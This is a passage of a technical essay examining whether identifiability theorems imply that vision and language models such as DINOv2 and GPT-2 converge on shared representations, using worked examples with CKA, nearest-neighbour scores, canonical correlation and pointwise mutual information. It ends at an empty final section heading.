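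| | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $c$ | Nearest neighbour of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.949 | 0.894 | $b$ |
| Second model | 0.976 | 0.987 | $c$ |

Shrinking the first coordinate makes all three vectors point more nearly upwards and brings $a$ closer in direction to $c$ than to $b$. In both models, $a$ is the nearest neighbour of both $b$ and $c$, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ is 2/3. Cosine is the relevant similarity because Huh and colleagues scale every representation to unit length before finding neighbours. Nearest neighbours can also change under ordinary distance: $b$ stays nearest to $a$ under this $A$, but multiplying the first coordinate by four instead of dividing it makes $c$ the nearest.

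CKA also changes. It is 0.98 between the two models in the table, but falls to 0.64 if $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by four. The possible drop is larger in high dimensions. If a representation has $d$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, increasingly stretching one of them lowers the CKA between the original and stretched versions towards $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.036 for 768 dimensions. The neighbour score falls too, because the stretched coordinate increasingly determines which items are close.

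The theorem therefore doesn't predict the scores that researchers report for vision and language models, even where it applies. Two models at the same optimum could have a neighbour score of 1 or one not far above chance. In practice, two language models of the same family agree on many neighbours, so something other than the predictions must favour some versions of the representation over others. Kornblith and colleagues point to gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. It converges first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so its solution can depend on a scale that can't be inferred from the final predictions. This effect of training could explain why real models agree on neighbours, but it doesn't follow from the uniqueness of the optimum.

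### Linear maps and rotations

A rotation matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$, so for any two vectors

$$(Qu)^\top(Qv)=u^\top Q^\top Qv=u^\top v.$$

A rotation preserves every inner product, so two models that agree up to a rotation get perfect neighbour and CKA scores. A theorem that guaranteed such agreement would therefore predict perfect scores, and one could measure how far real models fall short. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness up to rotation for one idealised kind of JEPA.

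Whitening turns the weaker guarantee into the stronger one, as Nelson and colleagues note. If $f$ and $f'=Af$ are both whitened, their covariance matrices are both the identity, and

$$I=\operatorname{Cov}(f')=A\operatorname{Cov}(f)A^\top=AA^\top.$$

So $A$ must be a rotation or reflection, and two models that satisfy the theorem would have identical neighbours after whitening. But whitening gives directions with almost no variance the same weight as the leading ones, so these are not the neighbours that Huh and colleagues counted.

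The choice between the two kinds of agreement also affects what the Platonic hypothesis means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that the hypothesis never specifies which transformations count as agreement, although its truth depends on them. If only distance-preserving maps count, models with different widths and objectives will generally not agree. If any linear map counts, the hypothesis can be trivially true on a small sample, because with more coordinates than captions, a linear map can usually send the caption vectors exactly onto the image vectors, or onto random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues criticized measures that ignore such maps for the same reason. The theorem avoids this problem because it requires a single matrix to work for all inputs, including those not used to fit it.

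The theorem also covers only the last representation before the prediction, whereas Huh and colleagues searched all layers for the best match. They averaged over the words of a caption too, but this preserves the linear relation, because the average of the vectors $Af(x)$ is $A$ times the average of the vectors $f(x)$.

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, and they get agreement up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

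$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}.$$

Here $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants, and $L$ now bounds how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If two networks produce the same outputs and their later layers preserve distances exactly, then $L=0$, and the earlier layers must have the same geometry as those outputs and hence as each other. The guarantee weakens quickly as distortion grows, and a distortion of 10% already gives $\epsilon=0.46\,c\Delta$. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in practice. Their result also assumes that training determines the network's outputs, so it compares repeated runs of one model on the same data.

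### How close trained models come

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear maps that maximize the correlation between two representations. The mean correlation is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear map of the other. This property makes CCA suitable for testing the theorem, but it also means that the two models in the example above would get a perfect score. Every experiment compared models with the same kind of data and the same task.

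The first experiment met all the conditions by design. The models had to sort points in a plane into 18 classes, well above the minimum of three, using a two-dimensional representation. The labels came from a network with the same architecture as the models, so a perfect solution was guaranteed to exist. Two models with different random starting weights reached the maximum correlation after about 4,000 training steps.

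In the second experiment, pairs of CPC models learned to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, using 64-dimensional representations. The theorem's conditions of unlimited data and perfect training no longer held. The correlation between the two models rose during training, and it was higher with more data and with larger networks, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units.

The last test used four published GPT-2 models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each model, reduced each representation to between 16 and 768 leading directions, and compared the models at the last layer and three earlier ones. The mean correlation between models approached 1.0 in the last layer and was lower in the earlier ones. This fits the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover these four models because their widths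 differ.

The GPT-2 result goes beyond the theorem's guarantee in another way, because the theorem assumes identical predictions and no two trained models make exactly the same ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make nearly equal predictions, as measured by KL divergence, without having nearly equivalent representations. They built pairs of models that agree on the most likely target for every input but arrange the other targets differently. As the target vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answer, and the targets on which they disagree have almost no probability left. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001.

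The proof of the original theorem shows why this can happen. It uses the log-odds of $M$ pairs of targets and gives no less weight to pairs of rare targets, whereas the training loss weights each target by its probability. Suppose the true probability of a token is one in a million, and a model estimates it as one in a billion. The log-odds are wrong by almost 7, but the loss rises by less than 0.00001. A language model assigns tiny probabilities to most of its vocabulary in any given context, so many of its log-odds could be wrong in this way.

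Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last layer. Two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one run, the truck cluster lay between cars and ships, and in the other it lay between cars and horses. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pairs because the two runs did not make similar predictions, despite their similar losses. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. In a simpler task with artificial data, wider networks gave more similar predictions and more similar representations, in line with the earlier CPC results.

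A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues compare the models' logits, which are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the model turns them into probabilities. If the average squared difference between the logits, $d^2_{\text{logit}}$, is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be high. Low KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every target has at least some minimum probability $\tau$, and then

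$$d^2_{\text{logit}}\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the divergence about 23 million, so the bound is useless at any realistic level of training. The choice of measure also mattered when small networks were trained to imitate a larger one. Networks that matched the larger one's logits preserved its linear structure much better than networks that minimised the KL divergence, which is the quantity that ordinary language-model training reduces.

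## Which conditions fail for an image model and a language model?

Roeder and colleagues compare two models that give the same probabilities to the same targets after the same inputs. DINOv2 and a language model don't share inputs or targets, so the theorem doesn't cover the pair as it stands. That alone settles little, because a small change to a theorem can sometimes extend it to a new case. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe how they trained the image model. It differs from a typical language model in these ways:

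| | DINOv2 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A photograph | The text so far |
| Target | A second network's scores for another crop of the photograph | The next token |
| Source of the target probabilities | A running average of the model itself | The training text |
| Training data | 142 million images | Large collections of text |
| Width | 384 to 1,536 numbers | Up to 8,192 in the original comparison |
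| Vector the theorem could cover | A late layer of an extra network used only in training | The last layer |
| Vector that researchers compare | The best-matching layer of the image encoder | The best-matching layer, averaged over the caption's words |

### Inputs, data and width

The two models can take different kinds of input, because the proof doesn't depend on what the input is. As in Balestriero and LeCun's setting, we can treat both encoders as functions of the world state $z$ that the photograph and the caption depict. Suppose an image classifier and a text classifier of equal width gave the same probabilities to the same list of animal names for every $z$. If the names were varied enough, the two representations would differ only by an invertible linear map. This assumes that the photograph and the caption each preserve what the task depends on, which real pairs often don't.

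The image and text datasets also don't have to cover situations equally often, as long as they cover the same ones. About 79% of DINOv2's images are ImageNet pictures or were retrieved automatically for their similarity to ImageNet pictures, while a text collection has a very different mixture of subjects. But the theorem's loss averages a KL divergence over inputs, and an average of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. A model at the population optimum therefore gives the right probabilities after rare inputs as well as common ones. Frequency does matter when training stops short of the optimum, because errors on rare inputs then add little to the loss.

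*All or None* extends the theorem to models of different widths by comparing only the part of each representation that affects the predictions. The paper calls the dimension of this part the model's effective complexity. If two models make identical predictions, they have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map relates these parts of their representations.

The part of a representation that doesn't affect the model's predictions remains unconstrained. If only 1,000 of a language model's 8,192 dimensions affected its predictions, the other 7,192 could contain anything, but they would still influence CKA and the search for nearest neighbours.

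### The targets

The direct argument assumes that both models give the same probabilities to the same targets. A language model gives a probability to the token "cat", but DINOv2 has no output for that token, so the premise can't be stated for this pair and the argument doesn't apply.

DINOv2's own loss raises a further problem. Training uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher, and gives them different crops of one photograph. An extra network called a head turns each copy's representation into scores for a list of "prototypes", which are categories without names or preset meanings. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher, and training adjusts the student to lower the cross-entropy

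$$-\sum_k p_t(k)\log p_s(k).$$

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights.

This resembles next-token prediction. If we write $h$ for all but the last, linear layer of the head, the student's probabilities are

$$p_s(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(h(f(x))^\top w_k\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(h(f(x))^\top w_j\big)},$$

where $w_k$ is the vector for prototype $k$. The formula belongs to the softmax family, but the vector in it is $h(f(x))$. Researchers compare $f(x)$ with language models, and because $h$ is nonlinear, a linear guarantee for $h(f(x))$ doesn't carry over.

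The more serious obstacle is that DINOv2 learns its targets. The next token in a text is fixed, so every model trained on that text has to fit the same target. DINOv2's targets come from a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. Another training run might sort the photographs into different prototypes, and the data wouldn't rule out either sorting. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee agreement even between two runs of DINOv2.

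The mixture of training images can also affect DINOv2's optimum. The Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure adjusts the teacher's probabilities within each batch so that the prototypes receive roughly equal shares of the images. If more of the images showed birds, more prototypes could go to birds, which could lead to finer distinctions among them.

The loss has two other main parts. One applies a similar cross-entropy to hidden patches of the photograph, using a separate head. The other, the KoLeo regulariser, scales the representations to unit length and pushes each one away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. Rotating the representations doesn't change this term, but applying a general linear map does, so the term could favour some linearly equivalent solutions over others with the same softmax loss.

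The smaller DINOv2 models are a partial exception to the problem of learned targets. Oquab and colleagues trained them to imitate the largest one, so their targets come from the same model. This may raise the agreement between DINOv2 models of different sizes, and Koepke and colleagues used that agreement as a yardstick for agreement between modalities.

Reizinger and colleagues suggest that Huh and colleagues found similar representations across many objectives because those objectives were all forms of cross-entropy minimisation. DINOv2's main loss and next-token prediction both fit that description. But two models can both minimise cross-entropy while predicting entirely different things. The theorem behind the suggestion also assumes that hidden variables generate the data and that the classifier recovers them. Applying it here would require showing that photographs and texts share those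 hidden variables.

Balestriero and LeCun require a common distribution of positive pairs instead of common targets, and this requirement needs its own justification.

### What two different tasks would have to share

Two softmax models can have linearly related representations without sharing a single target. To see when, suppose that both inputs come from one world state $z$ and preserve what their tasks depend on. Let task 1 have the targets $y_0,\dots,y_K$, with true probabilities $p_1(y\mid z)$. Collect the log-odds of each target against the reference target $y_0$ in a vector:

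$$\ell_1(z)=\left(\log\frac{p_1(y_1\mid z)}{p_1(y_0\mid z)},\;\dots,\;\log\frac{p_1(y_K\mid z)}{p_1(y_0\mid z)}\right)^\top.$$

Write $F_1(z)$ for the model's representation of the state. If the model can represent the true probabilities, its inner products reproduce these log-odds at the optimum:

$$L_1^\top F_1(z)=\ell_1(z).$$

The columns of $L_1$ are the target vectors minus the reference target's vector. If they span the whole representation space, we can solve for the representation:

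$$F_1(z)=(L_1^\top)^+\,\ell_1(z),$$

where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute for an inverse when a matrix isn't square. The representation is therefore a linear transform of the task's log-odds. The same reasoning gives $F_2(z)=(L_2^\top)^+\ell_2(z)$ for task 2.

Now suppose that one matrix $C$ satisfies $\ell_2(z)=C\,\ell_1(z)$ for every $z$. Then

$$F_2(z)=(L_2^\top)^+\,C\,L_1^\top\,F_1(z),$$

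and a linear map takes the first model's representation to the second's. Conversely, if $F_2=BF_1$ for some matrix $B$, then $\ell_2=L_2^\top B(L_1^\top)^+\ell_1$. A linear map from model 1 to model 2 thus exists exactly when task 2's log-odds are a linear function of task 1's. If the map has to be invertible, each task's log-odds must be a linear function of the other's. For measures that subtract the mean, we may also add a constant vector.

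When the two tasks are the same, $C$ is the identity and the criterion gives the original theorem. The criterion also covers an image model that predicts English animal names and a text model that predicts the French names, as long as corresponding names have the same probabilities.

Even closely related tasks can fail the criterion. Suppose $z$ is a single number and each task is a yes-or-no question, with log-odds $z$ for one and $z^3$ for the other. Each model's representation determines $z$ exactly, so the two contain the same information, but no linear map relates them. Nearest neighbours can also differ. Among the states 0, 1 and 1.8, the nearest neighbour of 1 is 1.8 in the first model but 0 in the second, because the cubes are 0, 1 and about 5.8.

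Averaging a language model's last-layer representations over a caption's words corresponds to averaging the log-odds of the next token after each word. For an image model to match this average linearly, its own log-odds would have to determine how likely tokens such as "the" or "sitting" are to follow the caption's words. That likelihood depends partly on grammar, which a photograph doesn't show.

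### A world of colours and shapes

Take a world of objects that are red or blue and circular or square, with all four combinations equally common. One model learns to predict a colour label and the other a shape label. Each label is correct 90% of the time, so the log-odds are $\log 9\approx2.2$ in one direction or the other. With two targets per task, a one-dimensional representation satisfies the diversity condition. Up to a scale factor, the two optima are:

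| World state | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Red square | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Blue circle | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| Blue square | −2.2 | −2.2 |

Each model is identifiable, because a second colour model at the optimum would have the first one's column multiplied by a constant, and the same is true for shape models. But no function, even a nonlinear one, could turn the colour model's column into the shape model's, because the red circle and the red square have the same value in the colour model and different values in the shape model.

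CKA between the two models is 0. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ is also 0, below the chance level of 1/3, because no state has the same nearest neighbour in both models. For example, the red circle's nearest neighbour is the red square in the colour model and the blue circle in the shape model.

If both models had the same architecture, received the same pictures and perfectly minimised the same kind of loss, the result would be the same. Having a unique optimum for each model doesn't make the two optima alike.

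### Overlapping tasks

Most real tasks have something in common. Let the objects also be large or small, independently of colour and shape. One model now predicts colour $c$ and size $r$ together, and the other predicts shape $s$ and size $r$, where each variable equals 1 or −1. At the optimum, the first representation is a linear transform of $(c,r)$ and the second of $(s,r)$. They share only a size direction, so their canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

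CKA and the neighbour score also depend on how strongly each model scales the shared direction, which the optimum leaves open. Suppose that both models multiply size by a factor $a$, which gives the representations $(c,ar)$ and $(s,ar)$ for the eight possible states:

| Measure | $a=2$ | $a=1/2$ | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| CKA | 0.94 | 0.06 | – |
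| Neighbour score, $k=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Neighbour score, $k=3$ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

When $a=2$, each state's three nearest neighbours in both models are the three other states of the same size, but the models disagree completely on which of the three is nearest. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in real vision and language models, which agree on a few leading directions and much less on fine order. Partly shared tasks could produce that pattern if the shared directions also had the largest variance, but the theorem doesn't imply that they would.

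A linear map can also exist in only one direction. If one model predicts both colour and shape and the other predicts only colour, a linear map takes the first representation to the second, but no map recovers the first from the second.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied how the choice of tasks affects trained networks. Park trained small language models on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle formed by three. The models received only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, so they had to work out where the cities were to answer well.

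Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. A linear map could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these models. As in the example of $z$ and $z^3$, models with much the same information had different geometries.

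Training on several tasks made the models more alike, even when they had no task in common. The average CKA between such models rose when each was trained on two tasks instead of one, then levelled off at about 0.85 in the middle layers. Poor learning doesn't explain the single-task models' lower CKA, because they also reached high accuracy, except on one task that no model learned when trained on it alone. Park left that task out of the average.

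These tasks have different names, but they all depend on the same coordinates, whereas colour and shape are unrelated. The experiment thus supports convergence between models whose tasks draw on the same variables. Park also notes that all the models had the same architecture and received the same kind of input.

### Models that only approach the optimum

*Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024) describes two problems that remain even when models share a task. Models with different starting weights rarely assign exactly the same likelihood to the data, and models with nearly optimal losses can still have very different representations.

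*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves the second point for datasets with one label per input. On these datasets, the loss doesn't depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels.

The paper also introduces a distance that takes these small probabilities into account. For each target $y$, its main part compares the two models' log-probabilities across inputs:

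$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}.$$

For the first model, the scale $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the target's log-odds against a reference target, and $\psi'(y)$ is the same for the second model. The log-likelihood variance distance is the largest of these values and of similar ones that compare the models across targets, with small extra terms for differences in scale. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, a dissimilarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the representation's width.

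This distance correctly separates the artificial pairs of models that had almost equal predictions but unrelated representations, staying at about 1.32 while their KL divergence fell almost to zero. But the guarantee is hard to use because it is informative only if $\epsilon<1/(2M)$, which is about 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. Even for the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the limit is 0.25, the measured distance was about 1.55.

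The logit distance from the 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues gives a simpler bound on the mean canonical correlation:

$$m_{\text{CCA}}\ge1-\frac{d^2_{\text{logit}}}{M\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of its $M$ directions. With $M=768$ and $\mu=1$, a squared distance of 77 guarantees a correlation of about 0.9, but with $\mu=0.01$ the same distance gives no guarantee about the correlation.

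Their experiment with artificial pictures of birds shows how much the choice of distance can matter. They trained a teacher network to recognise 33 kinds of bird and an attribute such as the colour of the crest. They then trained students of the same architecture and width to match the teacher's predictions for the kinds of bird, with either KL divergence or the absolute difference between logits as the distance.

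| | Accuracy on kinds of bird | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Accuracy on attributes, from a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | – | 0.92 |
| KL students | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Logit students | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The KL students recognised the birds as well as the teacher did, but the attributes had almost vanished from the linear structure of their representations. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.03. All the students had the teacher's inputs, targets and width, so an inexact match alone was enough to break the agreement. However, these representations had ten dimensions, and larger models often agree better than the bounds guarantee, as the GPT-2 comparison showed. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the early phase of training may be one reason.

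### Approximate agreement in earlier layers

Nelson and colleagues' result for earlier layers assumes that training determines a network's outputs exactly. For a masked autoencoder with a squared-error loss, that output is the average of everything the hidden patches could contain, given the visible ones. The result allows a different kind of approximation, in which the later layers may distort distances. The less they distort them, the more closely the earlier layers must agree across networks.

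They tested this prediction on small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. An adjustable parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, limits how much the decoder can stretch or shrink small distances, to a factor of at most $1/\alpha^3$. At $\alpha=1$ the decoder preserves these distances, and at $\alpha=0.5$ the limit is a factor of 8. Pairs of autoencoders with less distortion matched more closely, as predicted.

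They also compared published models, expressing the average error after alignment as a share of the diameter of the representation space:

| Pair | Reordering coordinates only | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models, 160 million parameters | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Two ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent. That seems generous, since the best linear map removes only about 40% of the error left after reordering the coordinates.

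In principle, this theory could cover DINOv2's head. If the head outputs of two image models matched and the heads barely distorted distances, the models' encoders would have to match approximately too. But every pair of models in the experiments shared a loss and a dataset, and DINOv2 and a language model have no common output to compare.

### Training error and task mismatch

The distances in Nielsen and colleagues' work have the same limitation, because they compare two models' probabilities for the same target after the same input. The log-odds criterion doesn't, and it also extends to approximate cases. Suppose that

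$$\ell_2(z)=C\,\ell_1(z)+\rho(z),$$

where $\rho$ is the part of task 2's log-odds that the linear function $C\ell_1$ misses. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two models' own errors in log-odds. Repeating the earlier steps gives

$$F_2=BF_1+(L_2^\top)^+\big(\rho+e_2-Ce_1\big),\qquad B=(L_2^\top)^+CL_1^\top.$$

Better training reduces $e_1$ and $e_2$ but leaves $\rho$ unchanged, because $\rho$ depends only on the tasks. Larger vision and language models could therefore become more alike but still level off well short of a linear match. A closer match would require training tasks whose log-odds are more closely related.

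## Why did the hypothesis's authors expect a single endpoint?

Huh and colleagues expected differences between tasks to matter less as models grow. They gave three reasons why scale should leave fewer possible representations, and then derived a single endpoint for an idealised world. The reasons correspond to parts of the usual training problem:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(f,x)\big]+\mathcal R(f).$$

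Training searches a class of functions $\mathcal F$ for the one with the lowest average loss $\mathcal L$ on the data. The class is larger for bigger networks. The term $\mathcal R$ stands for anything that favours some functions over others, such as a penalty on large weights.

### More tasks

Every task and every training example constrains the representation. A model that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but a model that must also name animals and judge distances can't. If $S_M$ is the set of representations that are good enough for $M$ tasks, adding another task can only remove members:

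$$S_{M+1}\subseteq S_M.$$

Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They argue that many modern training objectives already contain many different tasks, since predicting each hidden image patch or next text token is a separate problem. They expect the set of adequate representations to become very small with enough data.

The inclusion holds when the longer list of tasks contains the shorter one. An image model and a text model have separate lists, so their sets of solutions can both shrink without getting closer, as in the world of colours and shapes. Huh and colleagues assume that image and text tasks, because they both depend on the world $Z$, are more like Park's city tasks, which drew on the same variables. This assumption is about the content of the tasks and doesn't follow from their number.

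Tasks also set only a minimum on what a representation must contain. An adequate representation stays adequate if we add irrelevant coordinates or stretch an existing coordinate, so tasks alone never narrow the adequate representations to a single geometry.

### Larger models

The capacity hypothesis assumes that standard objectives have a globally optimal representation. A small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may miss it in different ways. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, so they should end up closer to it and to each other.

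This is plausible for models with the same objective. For different objectives, Huh and colleagues add the condition that they "share similar minimizers", but whether image and text objectives do so is the very point at issue. Let $D$ be the normalised Procrustes distance between the image model's optimum and the text model's optimum, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the distances of the trained models from their own optima. The triangle inequality gives

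$$D-e_1-e_2\;\le\;d(f_{\text{img}},f_{\text{text}})\;\le\;D+e_1+e_2.$$

Greater capacity lowers $e_1$ and $e_2$. If $D=0$, the models converge. If $D=0.8$ and both errors fall from 0.3 to 0.05, the possible distance between the models narrows from 0.2–1.4 to 0.7–0.9, so two large models could be further apart than two small ones. The capacity argument therefore predicts convergence only if $D$ is already small for some other reason.

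### Simpler solutions

A larger class of functions also contains more ways to fit the same data, so capacity alone might make models less alike. Huh and colleagues respond with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which is that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and larger networks more so. Developers often encourage simplicity through weight decay, which penalises large weights, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks favour simple functions even without these measures.

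The identifiability theorem allows two language models that make identical predictions to have representations that are stretched differently. A preference for simplicity could remove this difference by selecting the same stretch in both models.

Across modalities, however, simplicity depends on the input. Whether a scene is dark is easy to compute from pixels, but inferring it from a caption takes some knowledge of language. Whether a sentence is a question is easy to tell from its punctuation, but this property has no counterpart in a photograph. The simplest adequate image encoder and the simplest adequate text encoder could therefore organise the same scenes differently. Huh and colleagues describe the simplicity bias as a choice among ways to fit "the same data", but image and text models fit different data.

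### The contrastive derivation

None of these pressures determines what the shared representation would be. To work that out, Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of discrete events $z_1,\dots,z_T$, drawn from an unknown distribution. A deterministic one-to-one map takes each event to its observation in each modality, so every event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share an image or a caption.

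Two events co-occur if they happen within a time window of length $w$. The probability of drawing the pair $(a,b)$ from such a window is

$$P(a,b)\propto\sum_{|t-t'|\le w}\Pr(z_t=a,\;z_{t'}=b).$$

The learner receives positive pairs, which come from this distribution, and negative pairs, whose members come independently from the whole sequence. A negative pair $(a,b)$ has probability $P(a)P(b)$. The learner has to tell which kind of pair it has received. If both kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

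$$\frac{\Pr(\text{positive}\mid a,b)}{\Pr(\text{negative}\mid a,b)}=\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two events:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

It is zero if the events co-occur as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

The learner uses the inner product of two embeddings as its estimate of the log-odds. The loss is lowest when the estimate is right, so at the optimum

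$$f(x_a)^\top f(x_b)=\text{PMI}(a,b)+c.$$

With unequal numbers of positive and negative pairs, $c$ is the logarithm of their ratio. Other contrastive losses only train the model to pick the true partner of $x_a$ from several candidates, which allows an offset $c(x_a)$ that could vary between observations. But swapping $a$ and $b$ changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so the offset must be the same for every observation.

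A one-to-one map only renames events. Two images therefore co-occur with the same probability as the events they show, and so do the two captions. Both modalities have the same PMI table, which gives

$$f_{\text{img}}(x_a)^\top f_{\text{img}}(x_b)-c_{\text{img}}=\text{PMI}(a,b)=f_{\text{text}}(y_a)^\top f_{\text{text}}(y_b)-c_{\text{text}}.$$

The two constants don't affect distances, because they cancel from

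$$\|f(x_a)-f(x_b)\|^2=f(x_a)^\top f(x_a)+f(x_b)^\top f(x_b)-2f(x_a)^\top f(x_b).$$

The distance between any two images therefore equals the distance between their captions, so a rotation or reflection plus a shift maps one representation onto the other, and their CKA would be exactly 1.

This result is stronger than the linear map that Roeder and colleagues obtained. The same encoder processes both members of a pair, so no separate target vectors can compensate for a stretch of $f$. Replacing $f$ by $Af$ preserves the inner products only if $A$ preserves lengths and angles among the embeddings.

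### A world with three events

Suppose that the only events are the appearance of a fork, a plate or a tractor, and that they co-occur with these probabilities:

| | Fork | Plate | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 4/24 | 3/24 | 1/24 |
| Plate | 3/24 | 4/24 | 1/24 |
| Tractor | 1/24 | 1/24 | 6/24 |

Each row adds up to 8/24, so each event has probability 1/3. For the fork and the plate,

$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{3/24}{(1/3)(1/3)}=\log1.125\approx0.12.$$

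For the fork and the tractor it is $\log0.375\approx-0.98$. With $c=0.98$, these embeddings reproduce the whole table: (1.11, 0.38, 0) for the fork, (1.11, −0.38, 0) for the plate and (0, 0, 1.34) for the tractor. An image encoder and a text encoder at the optimum would both have to form this triangle, possibly rotated or shifted.

An exact fit doesn't always exist. With $c=0$, no vectors could reproduce this table. Its nine PMI values add up to about −2.07, but that total would have to equal the squared length of the sum of the three vectors, which can't be negative. Huh and colleagues therefore require the world to be "smooth enough" for a suitable constant to exist. The vectors also need enough dimensions, and a world with many events may need nearly as many dimensions as events.

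The example also shows what happens when an observation isn't one-to-one. If the captions use "tableware" for both the fork and the plate, the text model has only two observations. The PMI of "tableware" with itself is $\log1.3125\approx0.27$, and its PMI with "tractor" is still −0.98. The text model keeps the broad contrast between the table and the farm but loses the distinction between fork and plate. This resembles the pattern in real models, which agree more on coarse structure than on fine order, although lost detail is only one possible cause of that pattern.

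The mixture of subjects in the training data also matters. Suppose the text collection has far fewer passages in which tractors occur only with other tractors, so that the 6 in the table becomes 1 before we rescale the probabilities. Forks still co-occur with plates three times as often as with tractors. Yet the gap between the fork's PMI with the plate and its PMI with the tractor falls from $\log3\approx1.10$ to $\log1.125\approx0.12$, because tractors are now rarer overall. The frequencies of different inputs therefore determine the optimum in this derivation, whereas they had no effect on it in the theorem for next-token prediction.

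### Where real models depart from the derivation

DINOv2 and a language model violate all the main assumptions:

| Assumption | DINOv2 and a language model |
|---|---|
| Each event has one image and one caption | A photograph has many valid captions, and a caption fits many photographs |
| Co-occurrence probabilities are the same | DINOv2 pairs crops of one photograph, while a language model pairs a text with its continuation |
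| Both models learn contrastively, with one encoder for both members of a pair | DINOv2 imitates a teacher network, and a language model uses $f$ for the text and $g$ for the next token |
| The embedding has enough dimensions for an exact fit | A few thousand numbers at most have to represent an enormous variety of inputs |

The difference in training pairs is hard to remove. Huh and colleagues note that events could co-occur in space instead of time, so parts of a photograph might count as co-occurring events. But crops from a photograph of a dinner table pair a metal fork with a china plate under the same light, while a text may follow "fork" with "in the road". Images and text would give the same PMI table only if people wrote about things as often, and in the same combinations, as cameras recorded them. Balestriero and LeCun say the derivation covers an idealised contrastive learner,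 and they replace it with a theorem about JEPAs whose positive pairs link the same world states.

Next-token prediction does have a connection with PMI. Since $\log p(y\mid x)=\text{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(y)$, a language model at its optimum satisfies

$$f(x)^\top g(y)=\text{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(y)+c(x).$$

This is the PMI between a text and a token. The equation doesn't determine the similarity between two texts, $f(x)^\top f(x')$, which researchers use to compare models. Huh and colleagues cite Roeder and colleagues among the evidence that predictive learners also capture co-occurrence, but Roeder's theorem allows representations to differ by a linear stretch. Such a stretch can change the similarity between texts, so the theorem doesn't determine it either.

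Even some contrastive models fall outside the exact result. Huh and colleagues name SimCLR as an example of the setting, but SimCLR scales every embedding to length 1 before taking inner products, so every event would have the same inner product with itself. In the three-event world, the exact result requires that inner product to be 1.39 for the fork and 1.79 for the tractor, and no choice of constant removes the difference.

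### Shared statistics and shared reality

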